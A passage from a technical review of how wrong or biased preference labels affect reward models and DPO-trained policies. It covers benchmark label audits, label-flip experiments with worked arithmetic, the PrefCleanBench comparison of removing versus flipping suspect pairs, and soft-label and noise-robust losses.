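The suspect labels also help test the models. A good judge should reject many of them, so frequent agreement is a warning sign. Most reward models in the audit agreed with suspect labels about as often as other models did. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on 26 million curated pairs. It agreed with 78 percent of the suspect labels in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for the other reward models.

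If the same rates hold on RewardBench 2, an extra 40 points on about a tenth of the items would add almost 4 points to this model's score there. Liu and colleagues at Skywork reported 84.1 percent for the model and 82.1 percent for the runner-up, so the suspect labels could account for its whole lead. On JudgeBench, it scored 80.0 percent and the best earlier open reward model scored 70.2 percent. By the same calculation, the suspect labels would account for only 3 or 4 points of that 10-point lead.

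Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. One is accidental contamination, where benchmark items or close copies were among the training pairs. Skywork collected its 40 million pairs from the same public sources that benchmark builders use. The other is over-optimisation, where developers gradually adapt their data and choice of models to the benchmarks without training on any test items.

The training pairs probably don't contain copies of benchmark items. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with the opening prompt of a benchmark item. They later searched the prompts and answers for runs as short as five words, used a language model to filter out common phrases, and found no real overlap, though the search could have missed paraphrases. The Llama model scored high on RM-Bench's hard pairings, but the Qwen model trained on the same pairs did much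 worse. If leaked items had caused the high score, they would probably have helped Qwen too, although models differ in how much they memorise. The auditors couldn't search the training pairs for copies because Skywork has not released the pairs.

The model may also have learned the same rule that RM-Bench's builders used. Skywork's annotators had to look up factual claims, so a reward model trained on their verdicts might prefer a short, accurate summary to a long answer with one mistake. The model would then agree with many suspect labels in RM-Bench without any leak. This wouldn't explain agreement with a wrong answer key, so comparing the model's agreement rates for different kinds of error would help show whether there was a leak.

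The anomaly also casts doubt on another of Skywork's results. Adding discarded pairs with flipped labels raised the same model's score on the hard pairings from 86.5 to 93.5 percent, which looked like evidence that the discarded labels had been wrong. But about 13 percent of the hard labels are suspect when the four domains are weighted equally, as they are in RM-Bench's scores. At 93.5 percent, the model contradicts only 6.5 percent of the hard labels, so it must agree with at least about half of the suspect ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agreeing with wrong labels.

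Land and Bikel have published the suspect items, so testers can report scores with and without them. Maintainers of other benchmarks can repeat the audit if they have answers from enough models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious items was 98 percent with 114 models, 97 percent with 57 and 85 percent with 15. The original benchmarks remain in use. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) describes its test sets from RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench at their full original sizes.

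## Experiments that flip labels on purpose

Audits can't identify wrong labels with certainty. An experimenter who flips a chosen share of the labels knows which ones were flipped, and can train the same model with and without the flips. The results look contradictory. Reward models keep most of their accuracy with 30 percent of the labels flipped, yet 10 extra points of noise can lower a policy's win rate by 30 points. Another reward model developed a clear bias toward lists from at most about a hundred biased pairs. Simple arithmetic explains a good part of the apparent contradiction.

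### What random flips do to the scores

Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, and that a software fault then flips each label with probability e. A label ends up favouring A if the rater preferred A and the fault spared the label, or if the rater preferred B and the fault flipped it:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

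$$p' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With e = 0.2, the distance from an even split shrinks to 60 percent of what it was, so a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.74. Given enough labels, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns the 0.74. Its score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the gap falls from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, a little under half. A still has the higher score, and random flips can't change which answer leads as long as e is below one half, because the factor 1 − 2e stays positive.

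The table shows the same pair at several flip rates. The last column gives the number of labels needed to tell which of two close answers raters prefer, as a multiple of the number needed without flips. At flip rate e, this multiple is 1/(1 − 2e)², because flips multiply the lead by 1 − 2e while the random scatter of the votes stays about the same.

| Flip rate e | Learned preference | Score gap | Labels needed |
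|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6 times |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 100 times |

The amount of data needed to make up for flipped labels rises faster as the share of flipped labels grows. Flipping 20 percent of the labels raises it less than threefold. Flipping 40 percent raises it 25-fold, and going from 40 to 45 percent quadruples it again, to 100 times the amount needed with no flips.

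Flips also distort the scores slightly, because they compress large gaps more than small ones. No learned preference probability can exceed 1 − e, so with e = 0.2 no score gap can exceed ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, which puts A 4.4 ahead of C. After the flips, the labels imply gaps of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. The first two add up to about 2.1 rather than 1.34, so the reward model can only fit the three gaps approximately.

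### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The derivation assumes enough labels to reveal the 0.74, but most pairs have only one, which is very little evidence of whether someone flipped it. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) derives the limit on detecting flips. Someone who sees the label, knows the true score gap d and considers a flip as likely as not will still misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. That is 10 percent for a gap of 2.2 and 38 percent for a gap of 0.5. Finding every flip in n pairs takes gaps of around log n. For a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that is about 12, a gap at which only six raters in a million would prefer the lower-scoring response. A reward model can still learn the right preference if similar pairs outweigh the flipped ones, but rare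 kinds of pair have few similar pairs.

A reward model can also memorise individual labels instead of learning what share of raters support them. It then gives a flipped pair a large gap in the wrong direction instead of the compromise at 0.74. Pan and colleagues consider this a general tendency of reward models trained on noisy preferences. Memorisation should depend on how long training lasts. The experiments below that train for a single pass over the data show little sign of it. The HH-RLHF audit also found that DPO scored most of the flawed pairs against their recorded labels even after training on them.

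The most serious exception is noise that depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as a function of the content and the relationship between the two answers. The formula then applies to each kind of pair with its own e, which can exceed one half for some kinds even when the average is low. For example, if 90 percent of the pairs have a flip rate of 15 percent and the rest have a rate of 65 percent, the average is only 20 percent. In the second group, a preference of 0.90 becomes 0.38, so the reward model learns to prefer the worse answer.

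### What reward models tolerate

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels at random in four datasets, including HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They then trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that accuracy holds up until 30 to 40 percent of the labels are flipped. With 30 percent flipped, the reward models kept 79 to 95 percent of their peak accuracy.

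Those percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up, because guessing also gets half the pairs right. Llama-2-7B had the lowest figure, on HH-RLHF. If its peak accuracy there was 70 percent, which is typical for that dataset, it fell to about 55 percent and lost three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The same model kept 93 percent of its peak accuracy on UltraFeedback, so the choice of dataset matters a lot.

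The predicted probabilities moved towards one half as the flips increased, as the formula requires. They moved faster for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had more noise to begin with. Flips add to existing errors. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong at random, flipping a random 20 percent of all labels brings the total wrong to 35 percent. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30 percent of the labels reduced the average mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes from 0.18 to 0.09, so the reward models trained on untouched labels had been overconfident.

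Wu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* on all of HH-RLHF, training DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B for one pass over the data with several random seeds each. Flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa stayed above 61 percent with 30 percent flipped. The average score gap was much more sensitive, halving at a flip rate of 16 percent for DeBERTa and 33 percent for Gemma. Under the formula, the gap should halve at 25 percent if it is small and at a lower flip rate if it is large, so DeBERTa's result fits, but Gemma's gap shrank less than predicted. One pass may be too short for the scores to settle.

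Confidently right predictions became rarer as Wu flipped more labels, but confidently wrong ones did not become more common. This pattern fits shrinking score gaps and is evidence against memorised errors or a reversed order. But individual rankings changed more than accuracy did. The reward model trained with 10 percent of labels flipped disagreed with the one trained on the original labels on 11 percent of the test pairs. Most of these changes must have cancelled out in the accuracy figure, as some pairs became right and others became wrong.

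Flipping labels also made the reward model rely more on length. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29. A model can easily learn to use length from noisy labels, but it probably needs more and cleaner examples to learn the difference between a sound argument and a faulty one. Random noise in the labels can therefore bias the scores toward longer answers.

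Wu also chose which 30 percent of the pairs to flip instead of picking them at random. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the signal mostly intact: DeBERTa's ranking differed from the original model's on 23 percent of the test pairs, compared with 20 percent for random flips. Flipping the pairs with the smallest gaps raised this to 40 percent and nearly destroyed the signal. Wu attributes this to the model learning mostly from close pairs. That is plausible for correct labels, but a flipped label changes the scores more on a pair with a large gap than on a close one, so one would expect flipping the large-gap pairs to do more damage. The test should be repeated on another dataset before anyone relies on the result.

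Wu also showed raters flipped versions of their own labels. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. For four of each person's pairs, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. They objected in only 9 percent of the 200 cases, and many justified a choice they hadn't made. One participant praised the accuracy of an answer that described Lucifer as a planet. The page didn't show both answers together, which made the swap harder to spot. Still, asking raters to explain a label afterwards is a weak check for accidental mislabels.

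### Random replacement and one-step shifts

*Beyond Binary Preferences*, a March 2026 study of HelpSteer2, seems to report far greater tolerance of wrong labels. It corrupted between 25 and 100 percent of the labels and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting data. The reward model fits the full scale from −3 to 3 rather than only which response won. The table gives its average accuracy on RewardBench.

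| Labels corrupted | Random replacement | Labels reversed by it | One-step shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 11% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 21% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 32% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 43% | 84.6% |

Corrupting three-quarters of the labels reversed only about 32 percent of them, because a random draw from seven levels lands on the wrong side three times in seven and is a tie once in seven. The third column shows the percentage of labels actually reversed. The 72 percent accuracy at this level of corruption is therefore in line with what Shen and colleagues found.

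Moving a label one step up or down at random can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it, which helps explain why shifting even every label did no harm. Because the shifts have no common direction, the experiment doesn't test the effect of a bias that the labels share. Accuracy rises by almost four points when the share of labels shifted goes from 75 to 100 percent. If that rise is chance variation between runs, the drop when 25 percent of labels are replaced at random could be too.

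### When a plain classifier does better

Sun and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry formula is the best choice for noisy labels. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true scores and used a simulated labeller to produce 40,000 labels, of which 5 to 38 percent were wrong. The labeller made more mistakes on pairs with close scores.

The alternative ignores the pairing. It trains an ordinary classifier with every chosen answer labeled good and every rejected answer labeled bad, then uses the classifier's output as the score. In the test, each reward model picked its highest-scoring answer out of 500, and the true scores showed how good that pick was. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors increased.

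Picking the best answer requires only the right order, but the Bradley-Terry loss also depends on the predicted probabilities, which wrong labels distort before they change the order. This may explain the difference. The reward models were also small networks or decision trees on top of fixed embeddings, so the 10 percent threshold may not apply to reward models made by training the whole language model.

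In the same simulations, the flip rate depended on which answers were paired. When Sun and colleagues paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, training often failed to produce a useful reward model. The labeller was just as skilled as before, but it made more mistakes on close answers. Answers to different prompts usually have true scores that are further apart, and comparing them fixed much of the problem.

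### Why policies suffer more

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how label noise affects the trained policy. They had a small language model with 770 million parameters write eight answers to each prompt, either summaries of Reddit posts or replies to requests for help. They grouped the answers into four pairs and used a larger reward model to supply the correct labels. They then added 5 to 50 percent noise of three kinds to the labels and trained the small model on them with DPO. The same reward model compared the trained model's answers with those from before DPO.

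Each additional 10 points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when noise was below 30 percent, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40 percent. Training still helped at 45 percent noise, with win rates above one half, but made the model worse at 50 percent. Stronger regularisation, meaning a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model or more random disabling of connections during training, did not reduce the damage.

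The derivation predicts this curve rather well. A DPO score gap is β times the change in the log-odds between two answers, so a smaller gap means a smaller change in the policy's behaviour. Take two answers that the policy initially gives equally often, with labels that favour the better one except for random flips. If DPO fits the labels perfectly with β = 0.5, the value Gao and colleagues used, the policy gives the better answer with probability

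$$\frac{(1-e)^2}{(1-e)^2 + e^2}.$$

This is 99 percent at a flip rate of 0.1, 94 percent at 0.2, 84 percent at 0.3, 69 percent at 0.4 and 50 percent at 0.5. The successive losses are 5, 10, 15 and 19 points. A reward model trained on the same labels would rank the pair correctly at any rate below 0.5, so a test of its accuracy would show no loss. The real policies fell more steeply at the end, which fits the rising need for data in the earlier table.

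Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from this difference in measurement. Accuracy and best-of-N selection depend only on which answer scores higher, and random flips rarely change that until many labels are flipped. A DPO policy depends on the size of the gap between scores, which shrinks from the first flip. Wu had the corrupted reward models choose among up to 64 answers and scored their picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit disappeared completely only when 50 percent of the labels were flipped, which leaves no information in them. Even then, each reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

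Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of noise at the same rate, although two of them mostly affect close pairs. The effect of Wu's targeted flips did depend on which pairs were flipped. These results are compatible because Gao's noise leaves even the closest pair at least as likely to get the right label as the wrong one, while Wu reversed every pair in the chosen group.

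The amount of data and the clarity of the differences account for another part of the disagreement. Im and Li proved in 2025 that, for DPO and related methods, the share of wrongly ranked new examples stays close to zero as long as

$$e \le \frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right),$$

where N is the number of training examples and γ measures how tightly similar examples cluster in the model's internal representation. The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Increasing N from 1,000 to 100,000 brings the limit nearly eight times closer to one half, and looser clusters push it back down. The proof covers training that stops after a limited number of steps, which leaves little time to memorise errors. It also assumes two well-separated kinds of example and only two possible responses. Free-form chat answers are much messier, so the guarantee is better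 for explaining what helps than for predicting a safe flip rate.

### Less than one percent, all in one direction

The errors in all these experiments mostly cancel out. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested errors that don't. They started from UltraFeedback pairs with a clear difference in rating and deleted every pair in which either answer contained the format they were studying, such as a list or bold text. Then they added a few pairs whose answers were identical except for the format, and always labelled the formatted version as better.

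They trained a reward model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that also differed only in format. An unbiased reward model would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Prefers the list | Prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
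| 1.40% | 79.5% | not tested |

The starting set had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14 percent is at most about 100 pairs and 0.7 percent is at most about 500. Flipping 0.7 percent of the labels at random would have lowered a preference of 0.90 to 0.894.

A few hundred labels were enough to create this bias because no other pairs contradicted them. The answers in each added pair had the same content, so only format could explain the labels, and the deletions had removed every other pair that might have taught the reward model something different. In an ordinary dataset, some lists lose to better answers without lists, and those pairs would partly limit the bias. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect 500 pairs would have in such a dataset.

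But data can be just as biased without tampering. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all the pairs, it preferred bold text in 89 percent of the test pairs and lists in 92.5 percent. GPT-4, which supplied UltraFeedback's labels, preferred bold text in 89.5 percent of the same kind of pair and lists in about 76 percent.

The policies became more biased toward formatting than the reward models' labels would suggest. Zhang and colleagues had the reward models label answers written by a Llama chat model, then trained the chat model on those labels with DPO. It already used bold text and lists a lot, and all four trained versions used them more, including the one whose reward model was trained without biased pairs. They also tried methods that keep generating and scoring new answers during training. PPO produced a stronger format bias than ordinary DPO. A repeated form of DPO matched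 ordinary DPO's bias after a third of the data and then exceeded it. Adding a list is much easier than improving the content, so a policy trained to get higher scores learns to add lists first.

Deleting all pairs with bold text or lists removed the reward model's bias but also 57 percent of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat pairs dropped from 71 to 64 percent. Training the reward model to score format separately, and then ignoring that score, removed nearly all the bias without the loss.

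### Why more data does not remove a shared bias

Suppose raters compare a plain, accurate answer with an inaccurate one that uses a list, and the accurate answer is better by 1 point on the Bradley-Terry scale. Unbiased raters choose it 73 percent of the time. In one group of labellers, a software fault flips a fifth of the labels, which lowers the accurate answer's share to 64 percent. In another group, no labels are flipped, but every labeller adds 1.5 points for a list, so the accurate answer trails by 0.5 and gets only 38 percent of the labels.

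For this kind of pair, a reward model's score gap would fall within the range shown in the table 95 percent of the time. A positive gap means the model scored the accurate answer higher.

| Labels for this kind of pair | Random flips | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 to 0.98 | −0.90 to −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.44 to 0.70 | −0.63 to −0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 to 0.61 | −0.54 to −0.46 |

As with a majority vote, more labels raise the reward model's confidence in the right order when the errors are random flips, but in the wrong order when they come from a shared bias. The preference for lists reverses the order with far fewer wrong labels than the software fault produces. If one pair in ten is of this kind, the preference reverses about 3.5 percent of the dataset's labels, while the software fault flips 20 percent.

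*ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a general version of this example. An answer has 20 features, and its true score is a weighted sum of them, $w^{*\top}x$. The biased labeller uses the weights $w^* + \mu v$, where $v$ is an arbitrary direction and μ sets the strength of the bias. As a reward model is trained on more of these labels, its weights approach $w^* + \mu v$.

Even a bias too weak to reverse any preference can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a condition that raises the share of raters preferring one style from 50 to 53 percent. The score gap changes by only 0.12, which no accuracy test would detect. But DPO divides the gap by β to get the change in the policy's log-odds. With β = 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used, a policy that fits these labels gives the favoured style 3.3 times the odds it had before, on every prompt where the raters had that tendency.

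Methods that try to find and reverse flipped labels face the same difficulty. Luo and colleagues estimate each label's reliability while training the policy. They prove that, in a simplified linear setting, their method can recover the true preferences even when the flips depend on the content, if the initial fit already points in roughly the right direction. They need this condition because their objective has the same value if every label is reversed and "reliable" is swapped with "unreliable". To choose between these two solutions, they start from an ordinary DPO fit, which treats the recorded labels as correct.

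## PrefCleanBench: removing, flipping or discounting suspect pairs

A developer who suspects that some labels in a dataset are wrong can remove the suspect pairs, flip their labels, or keep every pair and change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm. PrefCleanBench, a benchmark from September 2025, compares the first two options. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) cleaned four preference datasets in 13 ways and trained a policy on each version. Removal usually did better than flipping. This is surprising if wrong labels are the problem, because flipping a wrong label corrects it.

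### Thirteen cleaning methods

Two of the methods use GPT-4o as a judge. It scores each answer from 1 to 10, and a pair is suspect if the rejected answer scores higher. One method removes the suspect pairs and the other flips their labels.

Six methods use reward models. Two of these rank the pairs by the average score gap of eight reward models trained on the dataset itself, and treat the lowest 10 to 40 percent as suspect. The other four use six public reward models, and treat a pair as suspect if all six score the rejected answer higher or, under the looser rule, if at least four do.

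The other five are rules of thumb. Two of them keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen using tags assigned by a language model. One keeps the most complex prompts, meaning those with the most tags, and the other keeps a varied set. Neither checks the labels. The last three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict an answer, then remove or flip pairs with unusual values.

PrefCleanBench used four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. The last has about 73,000 training pairs on harmful requests, labelled by people and language models together. For each version of a dataset, Llama-3-8B was first trained to imitate the chosen answers and then trained on the pairs with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. The table shows the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

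| Suspect pairs chosen by | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Score gap | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Score gap | Flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| All six reward models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
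| All six reward models | Flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| At least four of six | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| At least four of six | Flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | Keep only these | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied prompts | Keep only these | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Help from prompt, chosen answer | Remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Help from prompt, both answers | Remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
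| Help from prompt, both answers | Flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing the pairs that at least four reward models rejected gave the highest score on all four datasets. Flipping the same pairs also raised the score on HH-RLHF but lowered it on the other three, halving it on PKU-SafeRLHF. Five of the methods have both a removing and a flipping version, and removing scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons.

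Each score comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are hard to believe. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models reject cut the score to 3.27, yet removing those that at least four reject, which include all of the first set, raised it to 8.48. Policies trained on the uncleaned dataset with two other algorithms, CPO and KTO, scored 3.57 and 3.83. A policy trained on this dataset can evidently end up near 3 without any flipping, perhaps because small changes determine whether it learns to refuse or to comply. The drop to 3.18 is therefore weak evidence against flipping. HelpSteer2 offers better evidence, because all five flipped versions scored between 5.2 and 5.5, well below the uncleaned 6.51.

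Removing pairs by majority vote helps more reliably. Yeh and Li repeated the comparison with seven other training algorithms, and the cleaned data gave a higher average score in 30 of the 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. They also tried four other base models. Cleaning helped all four on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only two on UltraFeedback and one on HelpSteer2.

### Why removal can do better than flipping

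Suppose a share q of the suspect labels is wrong. If the developer keeps them all, the share of right labels exceeds the share of wrong ones by 1 − 2q. Flipping them all changes this difference to 2q − 1, and removing them makes it zero. With 70 percent wrong, flipping gives a difference of 40 percentage points, and with 40 percent wrong, keeping the labels gives a difference of 20. If wrong labels were the only problem, removal would hardly ever be the best choice. The success of removal suggests that many suspect pairs have some other fault.

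Yeh and Li read 50 suspect HelpSteer2 pairs and 50 that the vote had kept. The kept pairs mostly had a clear instruction or a specific question. Many of the suspect pairs had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or made up, and flipping the label doesn't improve them. Some of the suspect labels were correct, so flipping made them wrong.

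HelpSteer2 may contain another kind of pair that flipping can't fix. Yeh and Li used 9,125 pairs, which matches the size of the dataset before NVIDIA's researchers excluded the 22 percent whose average rating rounds to zero. If those pairs were included, about 2,000 labels were more or less arbitrary.

The training procedure also favours removal. Because the policy first imitates the chosen answers, removing a pair of bad answers keeps both out of that stage, while flipping only changes which one the policy imitates. An earlier experiment, in which flipping affected only the reward model, suggests that this matters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, flipped the 10 percent of HH-RLHF pairs with the lowest score gaps. On 100 harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting policy to an ordinary one 66 times and the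 ordinary one 10 times. In PrefCleanBench, flipping pairs selected by nearly the same measure lowered the HH-RLHF score from 6.00 to 5.25. The two studies may also have flipped different shares of the labels, since Yeh and Li tried shares from 10 to 40 percent.

PrefCleanBench offers another explanation for why the vote did better than GPT-4o. When both answers are harmful, GPT-4o has to choose one and so keeps about half of these pairs, while the reward models split, which makes the pair more likely to be removed. But if six reward models voted at random, at least four would reject the label only 34 percent of the time, so the vote would keep more of these pairs than GPT-4o does. The reward models' greater accuracy on other pairs is a more likely reason.

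### Better results without checking a label

Keeping only complex prompts raised the average score from 6.00 to 6.72 on HH-RLHF and from 6.32 to 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF. It made almost no difference on HelpSteer2 and slightly lowered the score on UltraFeedback. Since this method doesn't use the labels, the policy may improve after cleaning because the removed prompts were poor, so the improvement isn't evidence that the removed labels were wrong.

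The smaller dataset also shortens training. About 6,000 pairs are less than 4 percent of HH-RLHF, so one pass with batches of 64 takes roughly 94 DPO steps instead of 2,500. A policy trained for fewer steps has fewer chances to learn from bad pairs, whichever pairs remain. PrefCleanBench has no random subset of the same size to separate this effect from that of the choice of prompts. Random subsets had little effect in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, but those subsets still contained at least 40 percent of the pairs.

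Varying the amount removed doesn't settle the matter either. When Yeh and Li removed 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of HH-RLHF by score gap, the average scores were 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, with no clear trend. On UltraFeedback, removing more pairs made the results steadily worse, with the average score falling from 3.99 to 3.73.

### Models that clean the data and grade the result

Yeh and Li had no set of known wrong labels, so they couldn't measure how many errors each method found. Instead, they judged each method by the policies trained on its cleaned data, which other models graded. If the six voting reward models share a bias with the reward model that grades the answers, removing the pairs that go against this bias will raise the grade even if their labels were correct. This is a real risk because Yeh and Li chose the voters from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, where many models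 have a common base or similar training data.

Two other reward models gave the majority-vote policies the highest score in six of eight comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring, but one of the two has the same method and developer as one of the voting models. On UltraFeedback, that model scored the policy trained on uncleaned data higher.

GPT-4o also both cleaned the data and judged the results. It compared each policy's answers to 200 prompts with those of the policy trained on uncleaned data, using the same prompt as for the cleaning. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own choices. On HH-RLHF, the policy trained after GPT-4o's removals won or tied only 49 percent of the comparisons, against 71 percent for the majority vote. Selecting complex prompts did best, with 76 percent. Counting ties as successes inflates these rates. The PKU-SafeRLHF policy whose average score had halved still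 won or tied 55 percent.

People checked GPT-4o's verdicts on only 50 HH-RLHF prompts, for one of the cleaned versions. Their agreement with GPT-4o was high, which supports the largest gains but is little evidence for the small ones.

### Repairing labels in the HH-RLHF audit

The July 2026 audit of HH-RLHF by Song and colleagues doesn't show that repairing labels by flipping them is better than deleting the pairs, only that careful flipping needn't do much harm. Their best accuracy came from a run with repaired labels, 0.2 points above the deletion run, but the two runs used different versions of the training software. Another repaired run, which used the same version as the deletion run, did slightly worse than deletion. The two repaired runs also differ by 0.4 points.

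The audit also flipped labels more selectively, leaving ambiguous pairs alone and reversing only 1.8 percent of the training labels. If the six reward models in PrefCleanBench disagree with the crowdworkers roughly as often as the audit's language models did, a majority vote would flip tens of thousands of labels, many of them on ambiguous pairs.

The two studies also train and score models differently. Song and colleagues start training with DPO and count how often the trained model ranks a test pair correctly. PrefCleanBench scores the text that a policy writes after imitating the chosen answers, so bad answers left in the data can do more damage.

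### Soft labels

A developer can also keep every pair and trust each label less. The softened loss from the HH-RLHF audit by ten reward models treats every label as wrong with the same small probability. Wang and colleagues also gave each pair its own soft label. This loss treats the recorded label as right with probability $\sigma(\hat\mu)$, where $\hat\mu$ is the average score gap of the ten reward models.

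One user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The chosen answer is "That's a tough one", and the rejected answer gives useful advice. The average gap is −5.86, so the recorded label gets a probability of 0.3 percent, which almost flips it. For the earlier pair about a running routine, the gap is close to zero, so the probability is about 50 percent and training pushes the two scores together.

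On harmful prompts, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy trained with these soft labels 69 times out of 100 and the ordinary policy 7 times. On helpful prompts the result was much closer, 24 to 16. Soft labels raised the score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark, from 5.82 to 6.32. Flipping the labels of the lowest tenth of pairs raised it to 6.22, so most of the benefit didn't require a separate soft label for each pair. The method assumes that the ten reward models are right on average about pairs whose labels they contradict. If their training labels share a bias, the soft labels reproduce it.

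Conservative DPO, the version with one fixed probability, has done less well on data without added flips. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared it with plain DPO on UltraFeedback, using three base models and seven benchmarks. Conservative DPO won more than half of the head-to-head comparisons in only 3 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

This may be partly because soft labels shrink the score gaps a second time. In the earlier example, randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels lowers a preference of 0.90 to 0.74, and softening the labels by the same 20 percent then lowers it to 0.64. The order of the answers stays the same, and the softer target discourages memorising, but the policy learns a weaker preference than the raters had.

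### A loss that cancels random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r)$ be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)$ the loss for the opposite label. With a known flip rate e below one half, the corrected loss is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_c,y_r) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_r,y_c)}{1-2e}.$$

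To see why this works, call the ordinary loss A when the label is right and B when it is reversed. The recorded label is right with probability 1 − e, and the corrected loss is then ((1 − e)A − eB)/(1 − 2e). With probability e it is flipped, and A and B change places. The average is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)A - eB\big] + e\big[(1-e)B - eA\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]A}{1-2e} = A.$$

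The terms with B cancel, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, so the average is exactly the loss the developer would have computed from the right label.

The pair about the blue sky shows the effect on training. The half-trained model scores the Rayleigh answer 1.5 points above the vague one. The table shows how strongly training pushes the model towards the recorded label at an assumed flip rate of 0.2. The last column gives the average push when a fifth of the labels are flipped, and positive numbers favour the Rayleigh answer.

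| Loss | Label is right | Label is wrong | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.18 | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| Soft labels | −0.02 | 0.62 | −0.14 |
| Corrected loss | 0.52 | 1.15 | 0.18 |

With the corrected loss, the average push is 0.18, the same as ordinary DPO gives with no flips. But the individual pushes are larger, so a single wrong label does more damage than it would without the correction. The correction depends on similar pairs having enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong one.

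This is also why the variance grows. The two possible values of the corrected loss differ by (A − B)/(1 − 2e), and the difference between A and B is just the score gap Δ. A quantity that takes one value with probability e and another with probability 1 − e has a variance of e(1 − e) times the squared difference, so here it is

$$\frac{e(1-e)}{(1-2e)^2}\,\Delta^2.$$

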